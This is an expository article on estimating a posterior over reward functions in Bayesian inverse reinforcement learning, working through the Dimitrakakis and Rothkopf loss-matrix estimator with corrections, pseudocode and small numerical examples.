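# Estimating a posterior over reward functions from sampled policies in inverse reinforcement learning

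## Why inferring a reward from behaviour gives a distribution

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward, which represents what it is trying to achieve, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward as a number for each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that accumulates as much of it as possible. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), Russell introduced the inverse problem under this name in 1998, but Kalman had formulated essentially the same problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Some researchers want the reward itself, for example to study the motives of a person or an animal in an experiment. Others want a machine to learn a task from an expert. A machine that has only copied the expert's actions may fail when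 its surroundings change, whereas one that has the reward can compute a new plan.

More than one reward can usually explain the same behaviour, so Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over rewards. This distribution rarely has a formula, so they approximate it, often by sampling candidate rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed sampling policies instead and estimating the distribution from a loss matrix, which records how far each sampled policy falls short of optimal under each candidate reward.

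### States, policies and losses

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability τ(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function ρ(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

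For example, an agent could be in a flat with two rooms, left and right. In either room it can stay or move to the other. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the right room and 0 for each step it begins in the left. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s; π) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. For a policy that always picks the same action π(s) in state s, the value obeys a recursion:

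V(s; π) = ρ(s, π(s)) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′; π)

where the sum runs over next states s′. In the flat, the best policy is to go to the right room and remain there. From the right room it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. From the left room it collects nothing on the first step and then 10 discounted once, which is 9. These are the optimal values V*.

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the left room, moving has a Q* of 9 and staying has 8.1, because staying delays the move by one step. In the right room, staying has a Q* of 10 and moving has 9.1. In both rooms, the better action's Q* is higher by 0.9.

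Policy loss measures how bad a policy is under a given reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf define it as the largest gap, over all states, between the optimal value and the policy's own value:

ℓ(π, ρ) = max over s of [V*(s) − V(s; π)]

An agent that always stays put loses nothing if it starts in the right room but loses 9 if it starts in the left, so its policy loss is 9. An agent that moves on every step has values of about 5.26 in the right room and 4.74 in the left, and its policy loss is about 4.74. A policy is ε-optimal if its loss is below a threshold ε.

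### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Suppose we can't see the reward, but we see the agent start in the left room, move to the right one and stay there. A reward of 1 in the right room explains this behaviour, but so does a reward of 2 or 200, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number and doesn't change the ranking of policies. A constant reward, the same in both rooms for both actions, also explains the behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many rewards make a given policy optimal, and that these always include constant rewards. Ng and Russell had already named this "degeneracy" as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and offered heuristics for choosing one of these rewards.

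The ambiguity goes well beyond scaling the reward or adding a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes of reward leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Each state can be given any number as its new optimal value. The reward for each optimal action must then make the sum of that reward and the discounted value of the next state equal to this number. For every other action, the reward can take any value that keeps the sum below the number. The flat has four unknown rewards, one for each pair of room and action. The two state values can be any numbers, and the amounts by which the two non-optimal actions fall short can be any positive numbers. Complete knowledge of the optimal policy therefore rules out many rewards but determines none of the four.

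Some of the rewards consistent with the behaviour describe quite different motives. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave a four-state example in which one action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. An agent that keeps choosing this action might be trying to reach any of the three states. They concluded that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards, and theirs was the first Bayesian treatment of inverse reinforcement learning.

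### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write D for the demonstrations, a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. Bayes' rule combines a prior p(ρ), the plausibility of each reward before seeing any behaviour, with the likelihood P(D | ρ), the probability of that behaviour if ρ were the true reward:

p(ρ | D) = P(D | ρ) p(ρ) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

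The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the agent picks the action, π(aₜ | sₜ), and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state, τ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the second factor has no effect on the posterior. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so the product of τ terms is the same for every candidate reward and cancels between the numerator and denominator of the posterior. If the door in the flat sticks one time in five, a successful move contributes a factor of 0.8 under every reward, which leaves the comparison between rewards unchanged. The transition probabilities still matter because Q* depends on them.

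What remains is a model of how a reward produces actions. A strictly optimal agent would be a poor choice, because one slip would give the true reward a probability of zero. The usual choice is the softmax policy:

π(a | s) = exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The inverse temperature c sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At c = 0 it chooses at random. In the flat, where the better action leads by 0.9, it picks that action with probability 0.711 at c = 1 and 0.989 at c = 5.

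Suppose three candidates have equal prior probability: a reward of 1 in the right room, a reward of 1 in the left room, and a constant reward. The agent starts on the left, moves, and then stays twice. With c = 1, the likelihood under the first candidate is 0.711 cubed, or 0.359. Under the second, every observed action is the worse one, so the likelihood is 0.289 cubed, or 0.024. Under the constant reward, each action has probability 0.5, so the likelihood is 0.125. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.707, 0.047 and 0.246. After three actions, the left-room reward is unlikely, but the constant reward still has about a quarter of the probability.

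More data would lower the posterior probability of the constant reward, since a noisy agent that keeps favouring one room is evidence against indifference. But no amount of data would identify a single reward. Skalse and colleagues show that even when c is known, a softmax policy cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state. If Φ is 0 in the left room and 10 in the right, the reward of 1 per step in the right room becomes a reward of 9 for entering that room, a penalty of 9 for leaving it, and zero for staying there. Under both rewards, the better action in each room is worth 0.9 more than the other, so they predict identical behaviour at every c, and the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their priors. If c is unknown, the scale of the reward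 is again ambiguous, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the softmax as doubling c.

Dividing by the sum over actions matters because the normaliser depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir made the likelihood proportional to the exponential of the summed Q* values and treated the normaliser as a constant. Under that likelihood, adding 1 to every reward in the flat raises every Q* by 10 and, at c = 1, multiplies the score of a three-action demonstration by e³⁰, although the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called this likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Choi and Kim divide by the sum, as does most later work. Even then, the softmax is more a convenience than a finding about people. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or softmax-distributed. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found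 the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify", and their estimator replaces it with a prior on how far from optimal the demonstrator is.

Reducing the posterior to one reward discards information that can matter. Choi and Kim built a chain of five states in which the optimal action is always to move right, and centred the prior on the true reward. The posterior mean reward still made the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state, because the average included many rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. They preferred the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir had argued for the mean because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value in every state. The two results are compatible, since a policy can have the highest expected value under the posterior and still differ from what the demonstrator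 does.

### Approximating the posterior by sampling

With three candidate rewards, Bayes' rule takes a few lines of arithmetic. But rewards normally vary continuously, with at least one unknown number per state, so the denominator P(D) becomes an integral with as many dimensions as there are unknowns. The integrand is also hard to handle because it depends on Q*, which is linear in the reward only within a region where one policy stays optimal and has a kink wherever the optimal policy changes. Ramachandran and Amir found even the posterior mean hard to derive analytically under a uniform prior, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues report closed forms only in a few special cases. Computing the integral on a grid is impractical too, since ten trial values for each of twenty states make 10²⁰ combinations.

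A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the integral with an average over random draws. To estimate the posterior probability p that the right room carries the higher reward, draw n rewards from the posterior and report the fraction with that property. Each draw counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and so has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the fraction is p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error:

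standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Carnegie Mellon University's course handout *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) shows that 2,500 draws guarantee a standard error of 0.01 or less, since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The same argument covers any average with a finite variance, such as the mean reward in a room. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the draws, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* shows. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so sampling remains usable where a grid does not. Small probabilities need more draws for the same relative accuracy. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes 9,900 draws.

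All of this assumes that one can sample from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does so with a random walk over rewards whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Each step requires only the ratio of posterior probabilities at two points, so the intractable P(D) cancels. Successive draws are correlated, so n of them carry only as much information as some smaller number of independent draws.

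The heavier expense is in scoring each candidate. The likelihood contains Q*, and computing Q* for a new reward means solving the decision process for its optimal behaviour, which is a planning problem in its own right. Value iteration, the classic method, starts from a guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

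V(s) ← max over a of [ρ(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

One sweep of value iteration through the states takes about |A||S|² steps for |A| actions and |S| states, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, the error after n sweeps is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists a faster solver for approximate solutions. Its running time, up to logarithmic factors, is the number of states times the total number of actions, plus a term that grows as 1/(1 − γ). A faster solver reduces the computation for each candidate reward, but a standard sampler still has to run the solver at every step, perhaps thousands of times in one analysis, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues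 (2024) observe in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a problem with 1,000 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, running value iteration to an error of 0.01 on 2,500 candidate rewards takes about 660 billion elementary steps.

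## The 2011 estimator: sampled policies, a loss matrix and optimality thresholds

In a softmax model, the reward determines Q*, which determines how likely each action is. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead start by inferring the demonstrator's policy from the observed actions alone, then look for rewards under which that policy would be close to optimal. They link policy and reward through the optimality prior β, a prior on the demonstrator's distance from optimal.

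### A prior on performance

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf thought it more natural to state how good a demonstrator is than to pick a formula for the demonstrator's action probabilities. They had already raised this option in a footnote to their companion paper (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis), but the experiments in that paper used the softmax.

One argument for the change is that the inverse temperature c is hard to relate to performance. In the two-room flat, an agent with c = 1 has a policy loss of 2.6 when γ is 0.9 and about 27 when γ is 0.99. Someone who believes that an expert is probably within 1 of the optimal value would have to convert that loss into a value of c separately for each candidate reward. The softmax also fixes the pattern of errors, because the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value it loses. An expert who always makes the same nearly harmless mistake doesn't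 fit this pattern but still has a small policy loss.

The case against the softmax is not overwhelming. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis granted that a maximum-entropy argument might justify an exponential form, but noted that the existing maximum-entropy method did not use the value function in that way. A prior on loss also needs calibrating. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a loss of 1 is a tenth of the maximum in the first case and a hundredth in the second. Karlsson's master's thesis, *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers* (2014), implemented the estimator and reported that it was quite sensitive to its parameters and required knowledge of the size of the values in each problem. The advantage of β is that it is measured in units of performance, which makes a bad choice easier to notice.

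### The policy posterior

The estimator starts with the policy posterior ξ(π | D), a distribution over what the demonstrator does in each state. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not fix the prior on policies. Karlsson uses a separate Dirichlet prior in each state, which reduces the calculation to counting actions.

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, here the action probabilities π(· | s) in a state s. With the same parameter α > 0 for every action, its density is proportional to the product over actions of π(a | s)^(α − 1). If n(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a in s, the probability of those choices is the product of π(a | s)^n(s, a). Multiplying the two products adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameter α + n(s, a) for action a. The posterior mean is

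mean of π(a | s) = (α + n(s, a)) / (|A|α + n(s))

where |A| is the number of actions and n(s) is the number of visits to s. The transition probabilities cancel here as they do for rewards.

In the flat, suppose again that the agent starts on the left, moves, and then stays twice. With α = 1, the mean probability of moving from the left room is 2/3, and the mean probability of staying in the right room is 3/4. To sample a policy, one draws each state's action probabilities from that state's own Dirichlet distribution. The K policies are sampled independently, without a random walk. Sampling them also requires no planning, because the calculation doesn't yet involve rewards.

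### Rewards that make a policy nearly optimal

The next step is to decide which rewards are compatible with a sampled policy. Requiring the policy to be exactly optimal would be too crude, as an example in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows. An agent that can have a muffin, a cake or a soup picks the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. Exact optimality would rule out both rewards, although the agent loses only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second.

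Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore define, for each policy π and threshold ε, the set of rewards for which π is ε-optimal:

R(ε, π) = { ρ : ℓ(π, ρ) < ε }

This set grows as ε rises. Since the right threshold is unknown, ε has the prior β. With an exponential prior of rate κ, the probability that the demonstrator's loss is at most x is 1 − exp(−κx). At κ = 1, there is a 63% chance that the loss is below 1. The estimator relies on the assumption that β is the same for every policy.

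Within R(ε, π), a base measure λ determines how probability is divided. For a finite list of candidate rewards, λ is just a weight for each, and the simplest choice is equal weights. Restricting λ to the set and dividing by the set's total weight gives

p(ρ | ε, π) = λ(ρ) / λ(R(ε, π)) if ρ is in R(ε, π), and 0 otherwise.

The posterior over rewards averages this expression over thresholds and over policies:

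p(ρ | D) = ∫ ∫ p(ρ | ε, π) dβ(ε) dξ(π | D)

One can read the double integral as a procedure for drawing a reward. It draws a policy that is plausible given the demonstrations, then a tolerance ε from β, and finally a reward, in proportion to λ, from those under which the policy's loss is within the tolerance.

Later work has used similar sets with fixed thresholds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a declared upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality, forms the set of rewards that respect the bound, and intersects these sets across demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding imperfect experts can shrink the set of compatible rewards considerably. Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence that thresholds can work better than a noise model. They simulated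 20 demonstrators crossing a grid with 20 shortcuts, each of whom knew only one shortcut. Under the reward inferred from thresholds, truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best achievable return by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.550 under the reward from a maximum-entropy method, which models imperfection as random noise. The comparison shows how a noise model can go wrong when demonstrators make systematic mistakes, but it used one fixed noise level for every demonstrator and didn't test the 2011 estimator.

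A weakness of the fixed-threshold approach is that the bounds may be unknown in practice, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance. The optimality prior replaces this tuning with an average over thresholds, but it requires choosing β.

### The loss matrix and the sum over thresholds

Take K policies π₁, …, π_K from the policy posterior and N candidate rewards ρ₁, …, ρ_N. The loss matrix L has one row per policy and one column per reward, and its entry ℓᵢⱼ is the policy loss of πᵢ under reward ρⱼ. Replacing the integral over policies by an average over the K samples gives

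p̂(ρⱼ | D) = (1/K) Σᵢ ∫ p(ρⱼ | ε, πᵢ) dβ(ε)

This leaves an integral over ε for each policy, which needs no numerical approximation. The integrand depends on ε only through the set R(ε, πᵢ), and this set changes only when ε passes one of the losses in row i. The integrand is therefore constant between two neighbouring losses, and its integral there is that constant times the probability that ε falls between them.

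Suppose κ = 1 and a policy has losses of 0, 1 and 3 under equally weighted candidates A, B and C. If 0 < ε ≤ 1, only A qualifies. If 1 < ε ≤ 3, A and B share the probability equally, and if ε > 3, all three share it equally. Under β, these ranges have probabilities 0.632, 0.318 and 0.050. C therefore receives a third of 0.050, or 0.017. B receives the same amount plus half of 0.318, for a total of 0.176, and A receives 0.808.

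In general, let t₁ < t₂ < … < t_R be the distinct losses in row i, let t_{R+1} be infinity, and let Sᵣ be the set of candidates whose loss is at most tᵣ. The contribution of policy πᵢ to reward ρⱼ is

Σ over r with tᵣ ≥ ℓᵢⱼ of (λⱼ / λ(Sᵣ)) × (exp(−κtᵣ) − exp(−κtᵣ₊₁))

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf merge the losses of all K rows into one list of up to K × N thresholds. This doesn't change the answer, because a threshold from another row only splits a constant stretch in two. The sum is exact for the given policies and candidates. The remaining errors come from having only K policies and from representing a continuous space of rewards by N candidates. They prove a bound on the first error when the set of rewards is finite.

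Dividing by λ(Sᵣ) at every threshold keeps β as the distribution of ε. Weighting each candidate by the probability that ε exceeds its loss, and normalising only once at the end, would give large thresholds more influence because more candidates qualify at them. In the example, the result would be 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

### Corrections to the printed formula

Equation 4.6 in the paper is meant to express this sum, but it contains errors that affect anyone who implements it as printed. The simplest is a missing factor of 1/K, which does appear in the sentence before the equation. Without it, the probabilities add up to K when every term is defined. Karlsson repeats the omission in his derivation. Normalising the result corrects it.

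The equation has a more serious problem at the endpoints of the intervals. It multiplies the probability that ε lies between two neighbouring losses by the value of p(ρ | ε, π) at the lower loss. But Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf define ε-optimality with a strict inequality, so a candidate doesn't qualify when ε exactly equals its loss, although it qualifies everywhere else in the interval. The printed formula therefore gives each interval the set of qualifying candidates that belongs to the interval below. In the example with losses of 0, 1 and 3, no candidate would qualify on the first interval, only A on the second, and A and B on the last. If the undefined first term is treated as zero and the result is normalised, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.932, 0.068 and 0, instead of 0.808, 0.176 and 0.017. Candidate C could never receive any probability from this policy, whatever the prior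 on ε.

Evaluating the set at the upper end of each interval fixes this, as does counting a reward as compatible when the loss is at most ε. Both give the sum above under a continuous prior such as the exponential, because any single value of ε has probability zero. The last interval also needs an upper end, which must be infinity for the intervals to cover the whole upper tail of β.

The definition itself also fails when ε is below the smallest loss in row i. No candidate is then ε-optimal for πᵢ, so the numerator and denominator of p(ρ | ε, πᵢ) are both zero and the ratio is undefined. This normally happens when the policies come from a Dirichlet posterior. Such a policy gives every action some probability, so it is exactly optimal only under a reward that makes every action optimal in every state. Unless the list contains such a reward, every row has a range of small thresholds for which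 the ratio is undefined.

One repair is to condition ε on exceeding the smallest loss in the row, so that each policy keeps its full weight of 1/K. With an exponential β, this is the same as subtracting the smallest loss from every entry in the row, because once an exponential variable exceeds a value, the excess has the same exponential distribution as the variable. A policy with losses of 5, 6 and 8 would then contribute the same as one with losses of 0, 1 and 3. Another repair is to drop the undefined part of the integral and normalise the final probabilities. With κ = 1, the policy with losses of 5, 6 and 8 would then have less than 1% of the influence of the one with losses of 0, 1 and 3, since ε exceeds 5 with probability 0.007.

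Which repair is better depends on what the candidate list represents. If the true reward is certainly on the list, a combination of policy and threshold that excludes every candidate is impossible, so by the rules of probability it should be dropped and the rest normalised at the end. Conditioning row by row is closer to the original integral, in which the rewards have no effect on the policy posterior. If the list is a sample from a continuous space, an empty set may only mean that the sample is too small. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw rewards from a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are positive and sum to one. That space includes the constant reward and others arbitrarily close to it, so some rewards qualify at every positive threshold, even if none of the N candidates does. In that case, adding candidates would be better than either repair.

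### The algorithm

With these corrections, the procedure for a single demonstrator is as follows. It uses the row-by-row repair.

```
Given: demonstrations D, transition probabilities, discount γ,
       candidate rewards 1..N with weights λ(1)..λ(N),
       Dirichlet parameter α, rate κ, number of policies K

count n(s, a) for every state s and action a in D
for each candidate j:
    compute the optimal values V*(s) under reward j

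set p(j) = 0 for every j
for i = 1 to K:
    for each state s:
        draw the action probabilities of policy i
        from Dirichlet(α + n(s, a) for each a)
    for each candidate j:
        compute the values V(s) of policy i under reward j
        loss(i, j) = largest V*(s) − V(s) over all states s

    sort the distinct losses in row i as t(1) < ... < t(R)
    set t(R+1) = infinity
    for r = 1 to R:
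        S = candidates with loss(i, j) ≤ t(r)
        mass = exp(−κ t(r)) − exp(−κ t(r+1))
        mass = mass / exp(−κ t(1))
        for each j in S:
            add mass × λ(j) / (K × total λ of S) to p(j)

return p
```

The other repair is to omit the division by exp(−κ t(1)) and divide each p(j) by the sum of all the p(j) at the end. If the candidates are draws from a prior over rewards, they should have equal weights, because weighting them by the prior density would count the prior twice.

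Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf designed the method for several demonstrations at once, d₁ to d_M, each with its own policy and its own reward. The demonstrations might come from one person doing M tasks or from M people who approach the same task with different preferences. A hyperprior η, which is a distribution over priors, expresses how the tasks might be related. Their multitask version is:

```
draw N candidate rewards
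for k = 1 to K:
    draw a policy prior and a set of N reward weights from η
    for m = 1 to M:
        draw a policy for task m from its policy posterior,
        given that policy prior and demonstration d(m)
for m = 1 to M:
    build a loss matrix from the K policies drawn for task m
    sum over thresholds as above to obtain p(j) for task m
```

The 2011 paper doesn't specify where the reward weights enter the final sum, but the natural place is λ. In Karlsson's version, η supplies a policy prior and the parameter of β instead.

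As printed, the multitask algorithm doesn't pass information between tasks, because each round draws its priors from η without using the demonstrations, and all K rounds then count equally. The softmax algorithm in the same paper weights each round by the joint probability of all the demonstrations, and a similar weight would be easy to add here. With a Dirichlet prior, the probability of a demonstration is the product of each action's posterior mean probability given the actions before it. For example, the probability that a demonstrator picks a particular one of two available actions on all seven visits to a state is 0.125 if α = 1 and 0.40 if α = 0.1. Several consistent demonstrators would therefore shift weight towards rounds with a small α, which would improve the estimate for the next demonstrator.

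### What the sampled policies and λ represent

The rows of the loss matrix are guesses about what the demonstrator does, not optimal policies for some set of rewards, so they include the uncertainty left by a short demonstration. Suppose a perfect demonstrator in the flat has made the right choice seven times in each room. With α = 1, the posterior mean policy still picks the wrong action with probability 1/9. Its policy loss under the true reward is 1, although the demonstrator's own loss is zero. After 98 correct choices in each room, the loss falls to 0.09. An analyst who chose β to describe an excellent expert would therefore penalise the true reward early on because there is too little data, even though the expert made no mistakes.

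With a long demonstration, the sampled policies agree in the states the demonstrator visits often. Karlsson points out that in the limit they become identical, so the estimator averages K copies of the same value. The posterior over rewards still doesn't narrow to a single reward, because its spread depends on β, which the demonstrations never update in the original integral. A softmax model with a prior on c can at least learn from the data how consistent the demonstrator is.

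Before any demonstration, the model's prior over rewards is the average of p(ρ | ε, π) over β and over the prior on policies. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe λ as an unnormalised prior measure, but this is accurate only once a policy and a threshold are fixed. Rewards under which many policies do well have a larger share of the model's prior than of λ. The two coincide if β puts all its probability on thresholds so high that every reward qualifies for every policy, but then the demonstrations do not affect the posterior over rewards.

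Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so that reward belongs to R(ε, π) at every positive threshold. For a given policy, the ratio of a candidate's probability to its weight λ never increases with its loss. With equal weights, the constant reward therefore ranks first or ties for first under every sampled policy, and so in the posterior, whatever the demonstrator does. In the softmax model, by contrast, consistent behaviour can overturn this ranking. The result assumes that β is the same for every policy, so someone who acts at random is as likely to be near-optimal as someone who acts with perfect consistency. Either could be near-optimal by being indifferent between outcomes. Kim and colleagues have the same difficulty with fixed thresholds because their feasible set always includes the constant reward. They add constraints and then choose the reward under which the demonstrators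 most outperform a baseline policy. For the 2011 estimator, the simplest measure is to leave constant and nearly constant rewards off the list or give them small weights.

The scale of the candidate reward functions also matters. Dividing a reward function by ten divides all its losses by ten, which makes it compatible with more policies at any given threshold. The Dirichlet prior limits this problem by fixing the sum of each reward function's values, and Kim and colleagues normalise rewards similarly for the same reason.

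### States the demonstrator never visits

The demonstrations affect the rewards only through the policy posterior. With a separate Dirichlet prior in each state, actions observed in one state carry no information about the policy in another, so the posterior in an unvisited state is the same as the prior. If the prior's parameters are equal, the sampled policies choose each action there equally often on average. The policy loss still includes these unvisited states, because it is the largest gap over all states.

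Suppose an agent can stay in a corridor or enter a side room. In the room, one of four actions leads back to the corridor and the other three do nothing. The true reward is −1 for each step that begins in the room and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore stays in the corridor, and a long demonstration makes this part of its policy almost certain. It would also leave the room at once if it were there, but nobody observes this. A sampled policy that picks each action in the room with probability 1/4 has a value of −3.08 there, compared with the optimal value of −1, so its policy loss under the true reward is 2.08. A longer demonstration in the corridor wouldn't reduce this loss.

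A rival reward could instead give a penalty of 0.9 for entering the room and nothing for being inside. In the corridor, both rewards make staying worth 0.9 more than entering, so under a softmax model the demonstration would not change their relative probability. Under the rival, however, all behaviour inside the room is equally good, and the policy loss is practically zero. With κ = 1 and equal weights, this sampled policy gives the rival a probability of 0.94 and the true reward 0.06. The difference comes entirely from the prior on what the agent would do in a room it never enters, and favours rewards under which unvisited states don't matter.

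A softmax model avoids the problem because it predicts behaviour in the room from the reward, so an agent that dislikes the room would be expected to leave it. The 2011 model can't do this because the rewards don't influence its policy posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had made a related criticism of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, which requires a good estimate of the optimal policy. Such an estimate may be hard to obtain when the demonstrator doesn't visit every state often, and this objection applies equally to Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's own 2011 estimator.

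Part of the difficulty comes from asking which rewards fit a policy in every state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that reliably recovers the whole feasible set must query the expert at least as many times as there are states. They propose scoring each reward by how much the expert loses from the starting state instead of the worst state. In the corridor example, an agent that starts in the corridor and stays there loses nothing under either reward, so the two remain equally plausible. Karlsson kept the 2011 estimator but computed the loss only over states that appear in the demonstrations.

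## The estimator worked out on a two-state problem

Consider a problem with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one, and both actions always succeed. The agent collects the reward of the state it is currently in, and γ is 0.5. Four candidate rewards, written as (reward in A, reward in B), have equal base weights:

- ρ₁ = (1, 0), a strong preference for A
- ρ₂ = (0.75, 0.25), a mild preference for A
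- ρ₃ = (0.5, 0.5), indifference
- ρ₄ = (0, 1), a strong preference for B

In the demonstration, the agent starts in A and stays there. Suppose the policy prior gives equal probability to the four deterministic policies. The demonstration rules out the two that leave A. The remaining two, "go to A" (which moves from B to A and stays in A) and "always stay", each have posterior probability 1/2. They differ only in what the agent would do in B, where it was never observed. Averaging over these two policies involves no sampling error because they make up the whole policy posterior.

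### The loss matrix

An agent that stays in one state forever collects twice that state's reward, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that moves from B to A and remains there collects B's reward once and then twice A's reward, discounted by half, which comes to the sum of the two rewards. These two facts give every value in the problem, with the value from A listed first:

| | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ |
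|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Values of "go to A" | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Values of "always stay" | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Loss of "go to A" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of "always stay" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are the loss matrix. "Always stay" has a loss of 1 under ρ₁ because an agent that starts in B never reaches A, and a loss of 1 under ρ₄ because an agent that starts in A never reaches B. Every loss in the matrix is either zero or the difference between the two states' rewards.

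### From losses to probabilities

With an exponential optimality prior of rate κ = 2, the tolerance ε exceeds 0.5 with probability e⁻¹ = 0.368 and exceeds 1 with probability e⁻² = 0.135. The losses therefore divide the possible tolerances into three intervals:

| Tolerance ε | Probability | Rewards compatible with "go to A" | Rewards compatible with "always stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.632 | ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ | ρ₃ |
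| 0.5 to 1 | 0.233 | ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ | ρ₂, ρ₃ |
| above 1 | 0.135 | all four | all four |

In each interval, the compatible rewards share the probability equally. For "go to A", the first two intervals have a combined probability of 0.865, so ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ receive 0.288 each. All four rewards then receive a quarter of 0.135, or 0.034. For "always stay", ρ₃ receives all of the first interval, half of the second and a quarter of the third, for a total of 0.782. ρ₂ receives half of the second interval and a quarter of the third, for a total of 0.150. The posterior is the average of the two rows:

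| | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "go to A" | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.034 |
| From "always stay" | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.782 | 0.034 |
| Posterior | 0.178 | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.034 |

When an agent stays in A, the estimator correctly assigns low probability to a strong preference for B, but it assigns the highest probability to the agent being indifferent between the two states.

### Why the indifferent reward wins

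Like any constant reward, ρ₃ is compatible with every policy at every tolerance. Observing the agent in B wouldn't make another reward rank above it. If the agent moved from B to A, only the policy "go to A" would remain, and ρ₃ would still tie with ρ₁ and ρ₂ at 0.322.

Keeping ρ₃ is reasonable. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward isn't constant, because an indifferent agent may behave in any way. But under the softmax model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, ρ₃ would become unlikely after a few observations. In state A, staying is worth 0.5 more than moving under ρ₁, 0.25 more under ρ₂, the same under ρ₃ and 0.5 less under ρ₄. If the agent stays five times and c = 4, the four posterior probabilities are 0.688, 0.271, 0.041 and less than 0.001. An indifferent agent would stay five times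 in a row only about 3% of the time, and the 2011 estimator doesn't take this low probability into account.

The two rewards in each of the four candidates add up to one, as they do under the reward prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. The losses here depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which the sum doesn't determine. For example, the rewards (0.51, 0.49) also add up to one, but no policy can have a loss of more than 0.02 under them.

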